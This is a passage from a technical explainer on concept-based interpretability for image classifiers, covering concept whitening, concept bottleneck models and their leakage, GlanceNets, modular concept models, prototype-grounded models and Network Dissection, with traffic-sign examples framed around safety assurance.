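The covariance of the result is $W\Sigma W^\top = I$, the identity matrix, so every unit has variance 1 and no two units are correlated. Chen and colleagues use $W = D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^\top$, where the columns of $D$ are the principal directions of the cloud and $\Lambda$ holds the variances along them. This divides the cloud's extent in each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction, which makes a long, narrow cloud round. A concept whitening layer can replace batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks that centres and scales each unit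 separately but leaves the correlations in place.

Whitened data stays whitened when rotated. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^\top Q = I$, the covariance of $Q^\top\psi(z)$ is $Q^\top I\,Q = I$. In a hypothetical example, four pictures cross colour with shape, and whitening has produced the values in the two "unit" columns.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Axis *red* | Axis *octagonal* |
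|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 0 | −1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue octagon | 0 | 1.41 | −1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Each column has mean 0 and variance 1. The two units are uncorrelated, but each responds to both colour and shape, so whitening alone doesn't separate the concepts. Rotating by 45 degrees, with $q_1 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $q_2 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ as the columns of $Q$, gives the last two columns of the table, which are still white, and each depends on only one concept.

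To find the rotation, Chen and colleagues collect a set $X_j$ of $n_j$ example pictures for each of $k$ concepts and maximise the examples' average scores on their own axes:

$$\max_{Q}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\in X_j} q_j^\top\,\psi\big(f_{enc}(x)\big) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad Q^\top Q = I.$$

In the table, treating unit 1 as *red* and unit 2 as *octagonal* gives an average score of 0.71 for each, a total of 1.41. The rotation raises the total to 2, the maximum.

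### Alternating between classes and concepts

Training switches between two objectives. For most batches of pictures, $Q$ stays fixed while the feature extractor and the head learn to predict the class. Every 20 batches, the rest of the network stays fixed while $Q$ moves towards higher concept scores. An ordinary gradient step would leave the columns of $Q$ no longer at right angles, so the update uses the Cayley transform,

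$$Q \leftarrow \left(I+\tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I-\tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)Q, \qquad A = GQ^\top - QG^\top,$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the concept loss (the objective with its sign reversed) and $\eta$ the step size. Because $A^\top = -A$, the factor in front of $Q$ is itself orthogonal. In two dimensions, it simply turns the axes by a small angle.

The example pictures can come from outside the classifier's training data, which needs no concept labels. But the concept step can only turn the axes, so it can't restore a distinction that the feature extractor has dropped. In a later extension, *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues, including Rudin, suggest training the feature extractor on the concept objective as well.

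In a convolutional layer, each unit is a channel that produces a map with one value per image location. Concept whitening treats every location as a separate sample, so it decorrelates the channels across locations. To get one concept score per image, Chen and colleagues take the maximum in each small region of the map and average these maxima. The pooled scores can still be correlated across images. After training, $\mu$ and $W$ are fixed averages from the training batches, so the activations are white only on data that resemble the training data. If fog changes the means and covariances, the layer's output is no longer white.

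### What the layer costs in accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested the layer on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. They took their concepts from MS COCO, a dataset in which annotators drew boxes around 80 kinds of object, and used the cropped objects as examples. In each of five runs, they picked three concepts at random, replaced one batch normalisation layer of a trained network and trained the network for one more pass through the data. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They also trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions in 9,058 images, with the concepts *age under 20* and *size at least 10 mm*.

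In *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, a different research group, Hou, Xu and Chen, compared an ordinary network with concept whitening on two other collections of skin images, Derm7pt and SkinCon. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 50% is chance level.

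| Task and network | Measure | Ordinary | Whitened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, ResNet18 | Accuracy | 54.5% | 53.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Places365, ResNet50 | Accuracy | 54.7% | 54.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Places365, VGG16 | Accuracy | 53.6% | 53.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Places365, DenseNet161 | Accuracy | 55.3% | 55.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Malignant lesions, ResNet18 | Balanced accuracy | 71.65% | 72.26% | Chen and colleagues |
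| Derm7pt, ResNet18 | AUC | 89.48% | 86.50% | Hou and colleagues |
| SkinCon, ResNet50 | AUC | 80.85% | 79.49% | Hou and colleagues |

Later results roughly support the original claim that whitening doesn't hurt accuracy. The small gains on Places365 may be due to the whitened networks having had one more pass of training than the networks they started from. The largest loss, on Derm7pt, is bigger than the variation between training runs, but the test set contained only about 124 images. Barton and colleagues tried their extended layer at eight depths and found losses that were mostly under 2% and always under 5%.

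Any loss of accuracy should be small, because whitening and rotation are reversible as long as the cloud has some extent in every direction. The layer itself therefore discards no information, and the later layers can adapt to the new axes. For the same reason, unchanged accuracy is no evidence that the classifier uses the named concepts to decide.

### How well the axes match their concepts

Chen and colleagues first measured whether different concepts occupy different directions. For two concepts $i$ and $j$, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of pictures, one from each concept, to get $d_{ij}$, and divided it by the similarity within the concepts:

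$$\frac{d_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_{ii}\,d_{jj}}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that pictures of different concepts are about as similar as pictures of the same concept. In the 16th layer of a ResNet18 with seven concepts, the average ratio was 0.94 for the ordinary network and 0.35 for the whitened one. A third network was trained with an additional loss to classify the concepts from its first few units, but its ratio was still 0.85, so learning to tell concepts apart doesn't put their representations at right angles.

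Part of the drop to 0.35 follows from whitening, which spreads activations over all directions. Before division by the similarity within a concept, the similarity between concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. Combined with the ratios, this implies that the similarity *within* a concept also fell, from roughly 0.8 to roughly 0.14. Even two pictures of aeroplanes therefore have little in common in the whitened layer, where most of the 512 axes represent something else.

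Chen and colleagues' second measure, purity, is the AUC of a concept's axis in separating pictures of the concept from pictures of the other 79 objects. In the 16th layer, purity was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed". Across 14 concepts and several depths, the whitened axes usually scored higher than both the best single channel of an ordinary network and two methods that fit a concept direction after training.

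The comparison with the fitted directions may favour whitening. Chen and colleagues fitted those directions by contrasting crops of the target object with whole scenes, then tested them against crops of other objects. A direction that mainly distinguishes crops from scenes would fit the first contrast well but do badly on the test. The whitening layer instead learned seven concepts together, all from crops, with their axes constrained to be at right angles.

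Later tests suggest that the purity claim holds best for concepts that look very different. Barton and colleagues tested the original method on 36 detailed properties of birds, such as the colour of the nape. With the layer at the seventh of eight depths, the original method's average purity was 0.670, compared with 0.822 for their extension. For objects such as animals and sports equipment in Places365 networks, the gap mostly disappeared in deeper layers. The 0.822 figure is somewhat uncertain, because the same paper gives 0.616 for what appears to be the same network, depth and kind of comparison.

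Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, found a similar weakness with 9,173 images of crops, fruit and weeds. When they plotted the images by their scores for two apple varieties, Melrose and Fuji, the original method put nearly all of them in the same corner. In the fourth layer, the five images with the highest "Melrose" scores were all weeds. The evidence is limited to plots and a few top-scoring images, and Chen and colleagues had found that "bus" and "car" separated well even in an early layer. But telling speed-limit signs such as 50 and 80 apart is probably more like telling apple varieties apart than telling aeroplanes from beds.

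Dai and colleagues addressed the problem by arranging the concepts in a tree. Images of a general concept, such as "apple", should also score on the axes of its varieties. An extra loss keeps images of two varieties a minimum distance apart, but closer to each other than to images from a neighbouring branch. In their plots, the apple varieties are better separated. Accuracy was 69.49%, against 69.25% for the original method, but the experiment didn't include a network without whitening, so it doesn't show how much either method reduces accuracy.

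### Axes that carry a proxy

An axis can score well on purity without representing the concept it is named after. When Chen and colleagues put the layer at the second position in a ResNet18, the "airplane" axis had a purity of 0.818, but the pictures that scored highest on it showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The "bed" axis picked out warm colours, and the "person" axis picked out dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. Two layers can't compute anything as complex as an aeroplane, so the rotation aligns each axis with the closest feature available.

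The feature an early axis detects in place of its concept also depends on how the score is computed from the map. When Chen and colleagues used the map's plain average, the early "person" axis picked out dense textures. When they used its maximum, the early "bed" axis seemed to respond to boundaries between colours.

Deeper layers reduce the problem but may not remove it. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" in early layers, but lower in deeper ones. A sunset, however, rose in the "airplane" ranking with depth, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may have used the sky to detect aeroplanes. Barton and colleagues found that the axis for a green nape in a fairly deep layer retrieved several birds in front of green foliage. In the skin-lesion study, the axis for *age under 20* was purer than the directions found by other methods. But an image of a lesion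 doesn't show the patient's age, so this axis must rely on features that correlate with being under 20 in those images.

Purity can't distinguish an axis for *octagonal* from one for the word STOP unless some test pictures show one without the other. Probe accuracy has a similar weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often achieve high accuracy by relying heavily on spurious correlations, which makes accuracy an unreliable sign that a probe has captured its concept.

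The same caution applies to axes for input conditions. Chen and colleagues also trained axes for "cold", "moist/damp" and "warm" scenes. In the 16th layer, the ten top-scoring pictures for each axis seemed to match its label. But an axis for *fog* that responded to any grey, low-contrast area would retrieve foggy pictures as well as pictures of concrete walls.

### *Red* and *octagonal* after whitening

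Whitening removes every correlation in the training data, including those that also hold in the world. If red signs are often octagonal, two axes that measure redness and octagonality exactly will be correlated, and a whitened layer can't contain both.

Suppose that a feature extractor has one unit $r$ that is 1 for red signs and −1 for others, and one unit $o$ that does the same for octagonal signs. The two concepts occur in the same proportions as *octagonal* and *bright* in the earlier set of 1,000 pictures, so their correlation is again 0.8. The principal directions are the sum of the units, with variance 1.8, and their difference, with variance 0.2. Applying the formula for $W$ gives

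$$a_{red} = 1.49\,r - 0.75\,o, \qquad a_{oct} = 1.49\,o - 0.75\,r.$$

| Sign | Share of pictures | Axis *red* | Axis *octagonal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | 45% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Red, another shape | 5% | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| Octagonal, another colour | 5% | −2.24 | 2.24 |
| Neither | 45% | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Before whitening, the two units were perfectly separate. Afterwards, a red octagon scores only 0.75 for *red*, while a red sign of another shape scores 2.24. The *red* score now depends on shape as well as colour, so the layer has entangled the two concepts. A concept property that counted a sign as red when its score exceeds 1 would never apply to a stop sign.

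Rotation doesn't fix this. If the examples for each concept are a representative sample of the pictures that have it, these two axes already maximise the objective. A different rotation could make the *red* axis exactly equal to $r$, but the *octagonal* axis would then have to be $(o - 0.8\,r)/0.6$, which depends even more on colour. The distortion grows with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.98, whitening multiplies the difference between the two concepts, and any noise in it, by about 7. At exactly 1, as with octagons and the word STOP in GTSRB, the difference has no variance, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ doesn't exist.

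Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest allowing correlations within groups of axes and removing them only between groups. Hou and colleagues also plan to relax the requirement. Another option is to train on pictures in which colour and shape are balanced, so that there is no correlation to remove. $W$ is fixed after training, so the *red* and *octagonal* scores would still be correlated on real roads, as they should be.

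The original method also works best when the concept examples are crops that contain a single concept. Hou and colleagues argue that this is why it suits natural images with boxes around objects better than medical images, where several signs of disease occur together. Their version uses a separate concept classifier to find the regions relevant to each concept and computes $Q$ from those regions only. On Derm7pt, using these regions instead of the whole image raised the average concept AUC from 74.8% to 77.4%. Selecting regions would help less on traffic signs, because redness and shape occupy the same region.

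### Information outside the named axis

A whitened layer can have concept leakage even when the concepts are unrelated. This means that a concept's score also carries other information, which the head can use. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a whitened network to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4, with axes for "is 1" and "is 2" but not "is 3". The network passed the three checks that Chen and colleagues had used: lower correlation between axes, a higher AUC, and lower similarity between concepts. Yet Mahinpei and colleagues could predict any of the three concepts from any single axis, even an unlabelled one.

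One reason is that purity uses a single number per axis, while the head receives the whole map. For example, the four-location maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) have the same average, but the position of the 4 can carry information about another concept.

The other reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if one axis takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a second axis is 1 when the first is 0 and −0.5 otherwise, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second. Hou and colleagues describe whitened dimensions as "mutually independent", but whitening doesn't guarantee that. If the concepts are independent, Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising the mutual information between axes, which measures any kind of statistical dependence. Their network had only eight channels in the whitened layer, so the experiment doesn't show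 how strong the leakage is in a large network.

The unlabelled axes are a further problem for an assurer. With seven concepts and 512 axes, 505 axes have no assigned meaning, and the head can use all of them. In the skin-lesion study, Chen and colleagues measured each axis's importance by shuffling its values among the test images and comparing the classifier's loss with the original. Shuffling *age under 20* made almost no difference. The *size* axis was more important than most, at about the upper quartile, but the most important axis was unlabelled. Its top-scoring images suggested that it responded to the borders of lesions, which doctors also use for diagnosis. A concept property that mentioned only age and size would not have covered this axis.

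The extension by Barton and colleagues gives some of these axes a partial meaning. It divides axes into groups such as *nape colour*, each with labelled axes for known colours and one or more free axes. If an image has only the general label, training strengthens its score on whichever axis in the group already responds most. In one experiment, they included birds with blue napes but gave that colour no specific label. The birds grouped on the free axis had consistent colouring that matched none of the labelled colours. For traffic signs, a *shape* group could have labelled axes for octagons and circles and a free axis for rarer shapes. Barton and colleagues still whiten the whole layer, so correlated concepts such as *red* and *octagonal* would remain distorted, whether or not they belong to the same group.

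## Training a classifier to decide through concepts

A whitened layer with seven named axes still passes 505 unnamed ones to the head. A concept bottleneck model passes none. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied classifiers whose feature extractor outputs one score for each of $k$ named concepts and whose head receives only those scores:

$$\hat c = f_{enc}(x) \in \mathbb{R}^k, \qquad \hat y = f_{head}(\hat c).$$

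For a picture of a stop sign, the scores for *red*, *octagonal* and *number* might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the head computes the class from these three numbers alone. Koh and colleagues build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to $k$ units and adding a loss that penalises the difference between each unit's output and its concept label. Training therefore requires pictures with concept labels, which the finished classifier doesn't need.

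### Training the two parts together or apart

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the model. In independent training, the feature extractor learns to predict the concept labels, and the head learns to predict the class from the true labels. Sequential training uses the same feature extractor, as Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, spell out, but the head learns from the extractor's predicted scores. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

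$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f_{head}(\hat c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(\hat c^{(i)}_j,\, c^{(i)}_j\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ is the class loss, $L_C$ the concept loss, and $i$ runs over the training pictures. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary training without concepts. As it grows very large, it approaches sequential training.

They tested the methods on two datasets. The first contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts. The second contains 36,369 knee X-rays, and the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs. They used a linear probe to measure the ordinary network's attribute error.

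| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on knees, probably because radiologists use those ten concepts to assign the grade. The low attribute error on birds calls for some caution, because Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy attribute labels by majority vote. For example, if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network that recognises the species can then predict all 112 attributes correctly without detecting any of them in the image.

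Koh and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck keeps the network from using the background as a shortcut. They pasted each bird onto a new background, matching each species to one kind of place in training and reshuffling the matches for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of species wrong, while the three bottleneck models got between 48.2% and 49.6% wrong. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to many species sharing each attribute, which lets the network see it against many backgrounds. Road signs would benefit less, because some of their concepts, such as *octagonal* in GTSRB, belong to a single class.

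### Correcting a score by hand

If faded paint leads the model to give a stop sign a *red* score of 0.2, a person can overwrite the score with 1 and let the head recompute the class. This is straightforward with an independently trained head, which learned from zeros and ones. In the sequential and joint bird models, the head takes unbounded scores instead of probabilities. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced a wrong score with the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in the training data if the concept was present, and the 5th percentile if it was absent.

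They simulated the person by copying in the true labels. On the knee task, correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, presumably because its head had trained on true labels. On the bird task, a joint model whose head received probabilities responded better to corrections than the standard joint model, but its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the standard model.

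Correcting the concept scores can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with $\lambda = 0.01$, so that the grade counted far more than the concepts, replacing its scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The head had learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts they were named after.

Nobody will correct scores in a moving car, but an assurer can change them to test the classifier. Lowering the *octagonal* score and seeing whether the predicted class changes shows whether the head uses that score. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes only a value inside the model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the sign itself had a different shape.

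### A score for *red* that also tells the head about fog

The correction backfires because of concept leakage. Suppose a bottleneck has one concept, *red*, and the classes are stop signs and no-entry signs, which are equally common and both red. The engineer happened to photograph 90% of the stop signs in fog, but only 10% of the no-entry signs. Fog washes out colour, so the score for *red* is 0.9 in clear air and 0.7 in fog.

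With a threshold of 0.5, the *red* score gives the concept's true value on every picture. That value doesn't distinguish the classes, so a head that received only the true value would be right half the time. But a head that answers "stop" when the score is below 0.8 and "no entry" when it is above is right on 90% of the pictures, because the score also indicates whether there is fog. On roads where fog is equally likely for both signs, the head's accuracy falls to 50%. And if a person corrects the score of a foggy stop sign from 0.7 to 1, the head wrongly answers "no entry".

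Independent training can't produce this head, because it only ever shows the head zeros and ones. Sequential training can, since honest uncertainty about colour in fog is enough to create the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. Joint training goes further and rewards the feature extractor for creating the difference. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the score to 0.7 on the foggy half of the pictures raises the average concept loss by

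$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} \approx 0.13,$$

while the average class loss can fall from 0.69 to 0.33. Leaking pays off even at $\lambda = 1$, and at 0.01, which Koh and colleagues used for birds, it costs almost nothing. A very large $\lambda$ doesn't rule it out either, since a head with large weights can read the fog from scores of 0.90 and 0.89.

### Hard scores

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. Both kinds of red sign then score 1, and accuracy drops to 50%, which correctly shows that the concept list lacks shape. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) describes how rounded, or "hard", scores prevent leakage but reduce accuracy. Accuracy falls partly because rounding removes legitimate information about uncertainty. Some information can also still leak after rounding.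 If fog pushes some scores across the threshold, the resulting pattern of errors still gives the head information about the fog.

Shin and colleagues also include a compromise that treats each score as a probability, draws several sets of zeros and ones from it, and averages the head's answers. In the fog example, this doesn't help much. The draws for stop signs contain a 0 in 28% of cases and those for no-entry signs in 12%. A head trained on such draws would learn to give "stop" a probability of 0.70 after a 0 and 0.45 after a 1. Averaged over many draws, the probability of "stop" is

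$$0.7\cdot 0.45 + 0.3\cdot 0.70 = 0.525$$

in fog and 0.475 in clear air. The classifier would again answer "stop" in fog and "no entry" otherwise.

### GlanceNets and unfamiliar pictures

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) connects leakage to disentanglement. It calls a concept score aligned if the score depends on only one factor and consistently rises or falls with it. The *red* score in the example isn't aligned, because fog changes it too. The paper attributes leakage to a shift in the data, in which some factors hardly vary during training but vary in use, and the learned scores carry information about those factors.

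A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder (a later section explains these) with a classifier attached. It divides its latent space into concept scores, which the classifier can use, and other dimensions, which only help to rebuild the picture. The network can therefore encode fog in those other dimensions instead of in the concept scores. It also learns a typical point in latent space for each class. It rejects a picture if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original or if the picture lies too far from every class's typical point. Marconato and colleagues set the limits to include 95% of the training examples, so about one familiar picture in twenty falls outside them.

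GlanceNets were better aligned than concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons, as measured by a version of the DCI score (defined in a later section). The comparisons covered three datasets, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training pictures. Classification accuracy was comparable in 14 of the 15.

To test leakage, Marconato and colleagues trained two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on handwritten fours and fives only. They then used the models' scores for these concepts to predict whether other digits were odd or even, which the scores should contain no information about. They measured leakage as $2\,|a - \tfrac12|$, where $a$ is the accuracy, so guessing gives 0. The concept bottleneck leaked about 28% (64% accuracy) and the GlanceNet about 2%, but without its rejection step the GlanceNet leaked about 30%. In a second test, on simple drawn shapes whose position barely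 varied during training, the bottleneck leaked 80%, the GlanceNet without rejection 98%, and the full GlanceNet almost nothing.

Better alignment therefore didn't reduce leakage in these tests. Leakage fell because the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and Marconato and colleagues gave each rejected picture a random label, which by definition leaks nothing. Rejection removes leakage only for pictures unlike the training data, so it offers little protection in the fog example, where the training pictures include foggy signs. If they contained no fog, a GlanceNet would probably reject foggy signs, and an engineer whose ODD includes fog would have a classifier that gives no answer in those conditions.

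### Concepts predicted from other concepts

Besides containing too much information, the scores can contain the wrong information if the network has never learned what the concept looks like. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed the bill from a photograph of a bird. The model still predicted three properties of the bill with high confidence, and two of them even after they removed the whole head.

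To investigate this, they trained only the concept part of a bottleneck, on birds, on GTSRB and on artificial scenes. For GTSRB, they defined 43 concepts and assigned them to whole classes. Their main test for a pair of concepts is like scoring the cells of the *octagonal* and *bright* table separately, because it compares accuracy on pictures with both concepts or neither to accuracy on pictures with only one. On birds, the gap was largest for pairs with correlations near 1 and −1. GTSRB had enough pictures to test only 18 of its 903 pairs, and *octagonal* and STOP can't be one of them.

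One of the 18 pairs was the digits 1 and 2, which had a correlation of 0.64. Erasing the 2 from a sign changed the scores for both digits, while erasing the 1 barely changed either. In some training runs, neither digit seemed to matter, and Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the models used other correlated features.

The artificial scenes gave cleaner results. Each of 10,000 pictures contained two to four of six solid shapes. Heidemann and colleagues controlled how often two shapes appeared together, then tested on scenes without the correlation. The model recognised the torus (a ring) at any correlation, but its accuracy on the icosphere (a ball made of flat faces) fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations with less training data. For a model trained on half the data at a correlation of 0.89, accuracy on a test set with the same correlation did not reveal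 the problem, but three other checks did: comparing the two groups of pictures, removing the shape from the scene, and testing whether the pixels that most influenced the score lay on the shape.

At a correlation of 1, the damage could reach concepts outside the pair:

| Shapes that always appeared together | Cube | Cylinder | Torus | Icosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
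| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 77.2% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

In the second row, the cylinder wasn't part of the correlated pair. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders share visual features, and that the network doesn't learn these features if it can recognise "cube" by detecting a torus.

They tried two remedies. The first, training a separate network for each concept, raised the cylinder's accuracy by 21.1 points but left the cube's almost unchanged, so it removed the side effect but not the cause. The second gives more weight in the loss to pictures that contain only one shape of the pair. It raised icosphere accuracy from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. It can't be used when the correlation is exactly 1, as for *octagonal* and STOP in GTSRB, because there are no such pictures.

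### One module per concept

*Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2024) presents a complete design for classifying traffic signs with separate networks. Each concept has its own network, or module, and a simple rule combines their outputs. An engineer can then repair one concept without retraining the others. This is useful in a safety lifecycle, which requires repeated rounds of testing and repair, because retraining a whole classifier to fix one fault can cause another.

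Heidemann and colleagues could find one fault before training anything, by counting the concepts on which two classes differ. Most triangular warning signs differed from the yield sign only by their symbol. If the module for that symbol failed, the remaining concepts described a yield sign exactly. They replaced *triangular* with two concepts, one for triangles pointing up and one for triangles pointing down, which increased the difference from one concept to three. If the combining rule picks the class whose concept list is closest, a single wrong concept can no longer make the classifier confuse one of these warning signs with the yield sign. In simulations, the yield sign became much more robust to random concept errors, and the other classes hardly changed.

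Choosing the class with the closest concept list gave 97.66% accuracy on GTSRB with soft scores from the resulting 44 modules and 96.01% with hard scores. This rule involves no training, so it can't have learned to exploit leaked information, and the difference suggests that soft scores also contain useful information about uncertainty. A decision tree was slightly more accurate with hard scores (96.27%) than with soft ones (96.10%).

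The modules also make it easier to add data. A set of foreign road signs can train the module for a curve symbol even if the set has different classes and no labels for other concepts. Adding such data to four weak modules raised the average accuracy of each. The module for the exclamation mark on the general caution sign improved from 91.05% to 95.52%, but the gains for the other three were within the variation between training runs. The whole classifier's accuracy rose to 97.83%.

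Modularity removes interference between concepts during training and makes faults easier to locate, but it doesn't ensure that a module detects its own concept. Heidemann and colleagues didn't test for this in the modular design. Their most accurate module, at 99.996%, was the one for the word STOP. On GTSRB, a module that looked only at the octagonal outline could score just as well, so the engineer would have no reason to choose it for repair. Foreign signs could fix this too, if someone thought to add Mexican octagons with the word ALTO to that module's training data.

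### Prototypes as visible evidence

An engineer who wants to know what a module has learned can try to make it show its evidence. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, replace the direct step from picture to concepts with a comparison against stored example images, called prototypes. A segmentation network first cuts out the relevant parts of the picture. The model compares each part with its prototypes and gives each prototype $s$ a weight $q_s$, with the weights adding up to 1. Each prototype has a probability $\pi_{s,j}$ for every concept $j$, and the part's score is the weighted average

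$$p(c_j = 1) = \sum_s q_s\, \pi_{s,j}.$$

If a sign matches a red octagon with weight 0.8 and a red circle with weight 0.2, *red* gets 1 and *octagonal* gets 0.8. The model rounds both to 1 before passing them to the head, which limits leakage.

Halfway through training, the model replaces each learned prototype with the most similar image part from the training data. People can then inspect the prototypes and correct or delete wrong entries in a table that links them to concepts. In a test with coloured digits, Colamonaco and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the threes as ones and 30% of the fours as eights. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled pictures from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

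Accuracy otherwise stayed close to that of a standard bottleneck. On birds, the prototype model's species accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 63.6% for the standard bottleneck. On celebrity photographs, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3%. The table becomes tedious to inspect as it grows, and the bird model used 350 prototypes and the celebrity model 120. The bird model also skipped segmentation and compared representations of whole pictures, so a prototype can't show which part of the bird stands for a concept.

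The design makes mislabelled concepts visible, and masking the rest of the picture prevents the background from contributing to a part's score. But the design doesn't separate concepts that always occur together. For example, a stop-sign prototype would have the entries *red*, *octagonal* and STOP, and a person would rightly approve all three. But the comparison takes place in a learned latent space, so nobody can tell from the image whether a new sign matched the prototype by its outline or its lettering.

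### Labels from a vision-language model, corrected by people

All these designs need concept labels, and vision-language models can supply them cheaply. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) compared three bottlenecks trained on such labels with one trained on human labels for every picture. They also built a hybrid that uses human labels for only 340 examples, between 0.71% and 7% of the training data.

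The hybrid doesn't ask the vision-language model whether a sign is octagonal. It uses only the model's latent space, on the assumption that similar pictures lie close together even when the model's answers about single pictures are unreliable. For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads the human labels to nearby pictures. The similarity between two pictures with representations $z$ and $z'$ is proportional to

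$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is a distance learned from the data. A labelled picture at distance $\rho$ has 61% of the maximum similarity, and one at $3\rho$ about 1%. Far from any labelled picture, the method reports high uncertainty, which Debole and colleagues used to decide which concepts people should label next.

The table gives the F1 scores for the concepts. CLIP is a vision-language model, while DINO is a vision model trained without captions.

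| Dataset | All labels human | Best of three labelled by a vision-language model | Hybrid, CLIP | Hybrid, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes (Shapes3D) | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Skin lesions | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Class accuracy didn't reveal the poor concepts. On the faces, where the task was to predict gender, the bottleneck with 0.58 in the table had a class F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the one with full human labels. This is what one would expect if the concept scores leak, although Debole and colleagues didn't measure leakage directly.

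The hybrid corrects many wrong labels, and its confidence matches its accuracy much more closely than in the other bottlenecks. It separates concepts less reliably. On the faces, its disentanglement score was 0.40 with CLIP and 0.43 with DINO, compared with 0.75 with full human labels. Leakage also remains possible because its head receives soft scores. Debole and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

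## Separating labelled concepts in a trained network

Concept bottlenecks and whitening layers help only if someone trains the classifier with them. Often the classifier is already trained, perhaps bought from a supplier, and an engineer can only run pictures through it and record the activations. If those pictures are labelled for *red* and *octagonal*, the engineer can still look for the part of the representation that carries each concept, which may be a single unit or a direction that combines many units.

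### Single units as concept detectors

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested every unit of a convolutional layer against labelled concepts. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, with labels for 1,197 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they show where in an image a concept, such as a dog, appears.

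For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that only 0.5% of the values in its map exceed. They enlarge the map to the size of the picture, mark the area $M_k$ above the threshold, and compare it with the area $L_c$ labelled with concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|},$$

where the sums run over the pictures. A unit counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label with the highest ratio.

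The threshold is low. If the two areas are equally large, a ratio of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each overlaps the other. But a much higher threshold would rule out good detectors, because a unit marks only about 0.5% of the total area. If a concept fills 5% of the total area, a unit that marks nothing outside it has a ratio of about 0.1.

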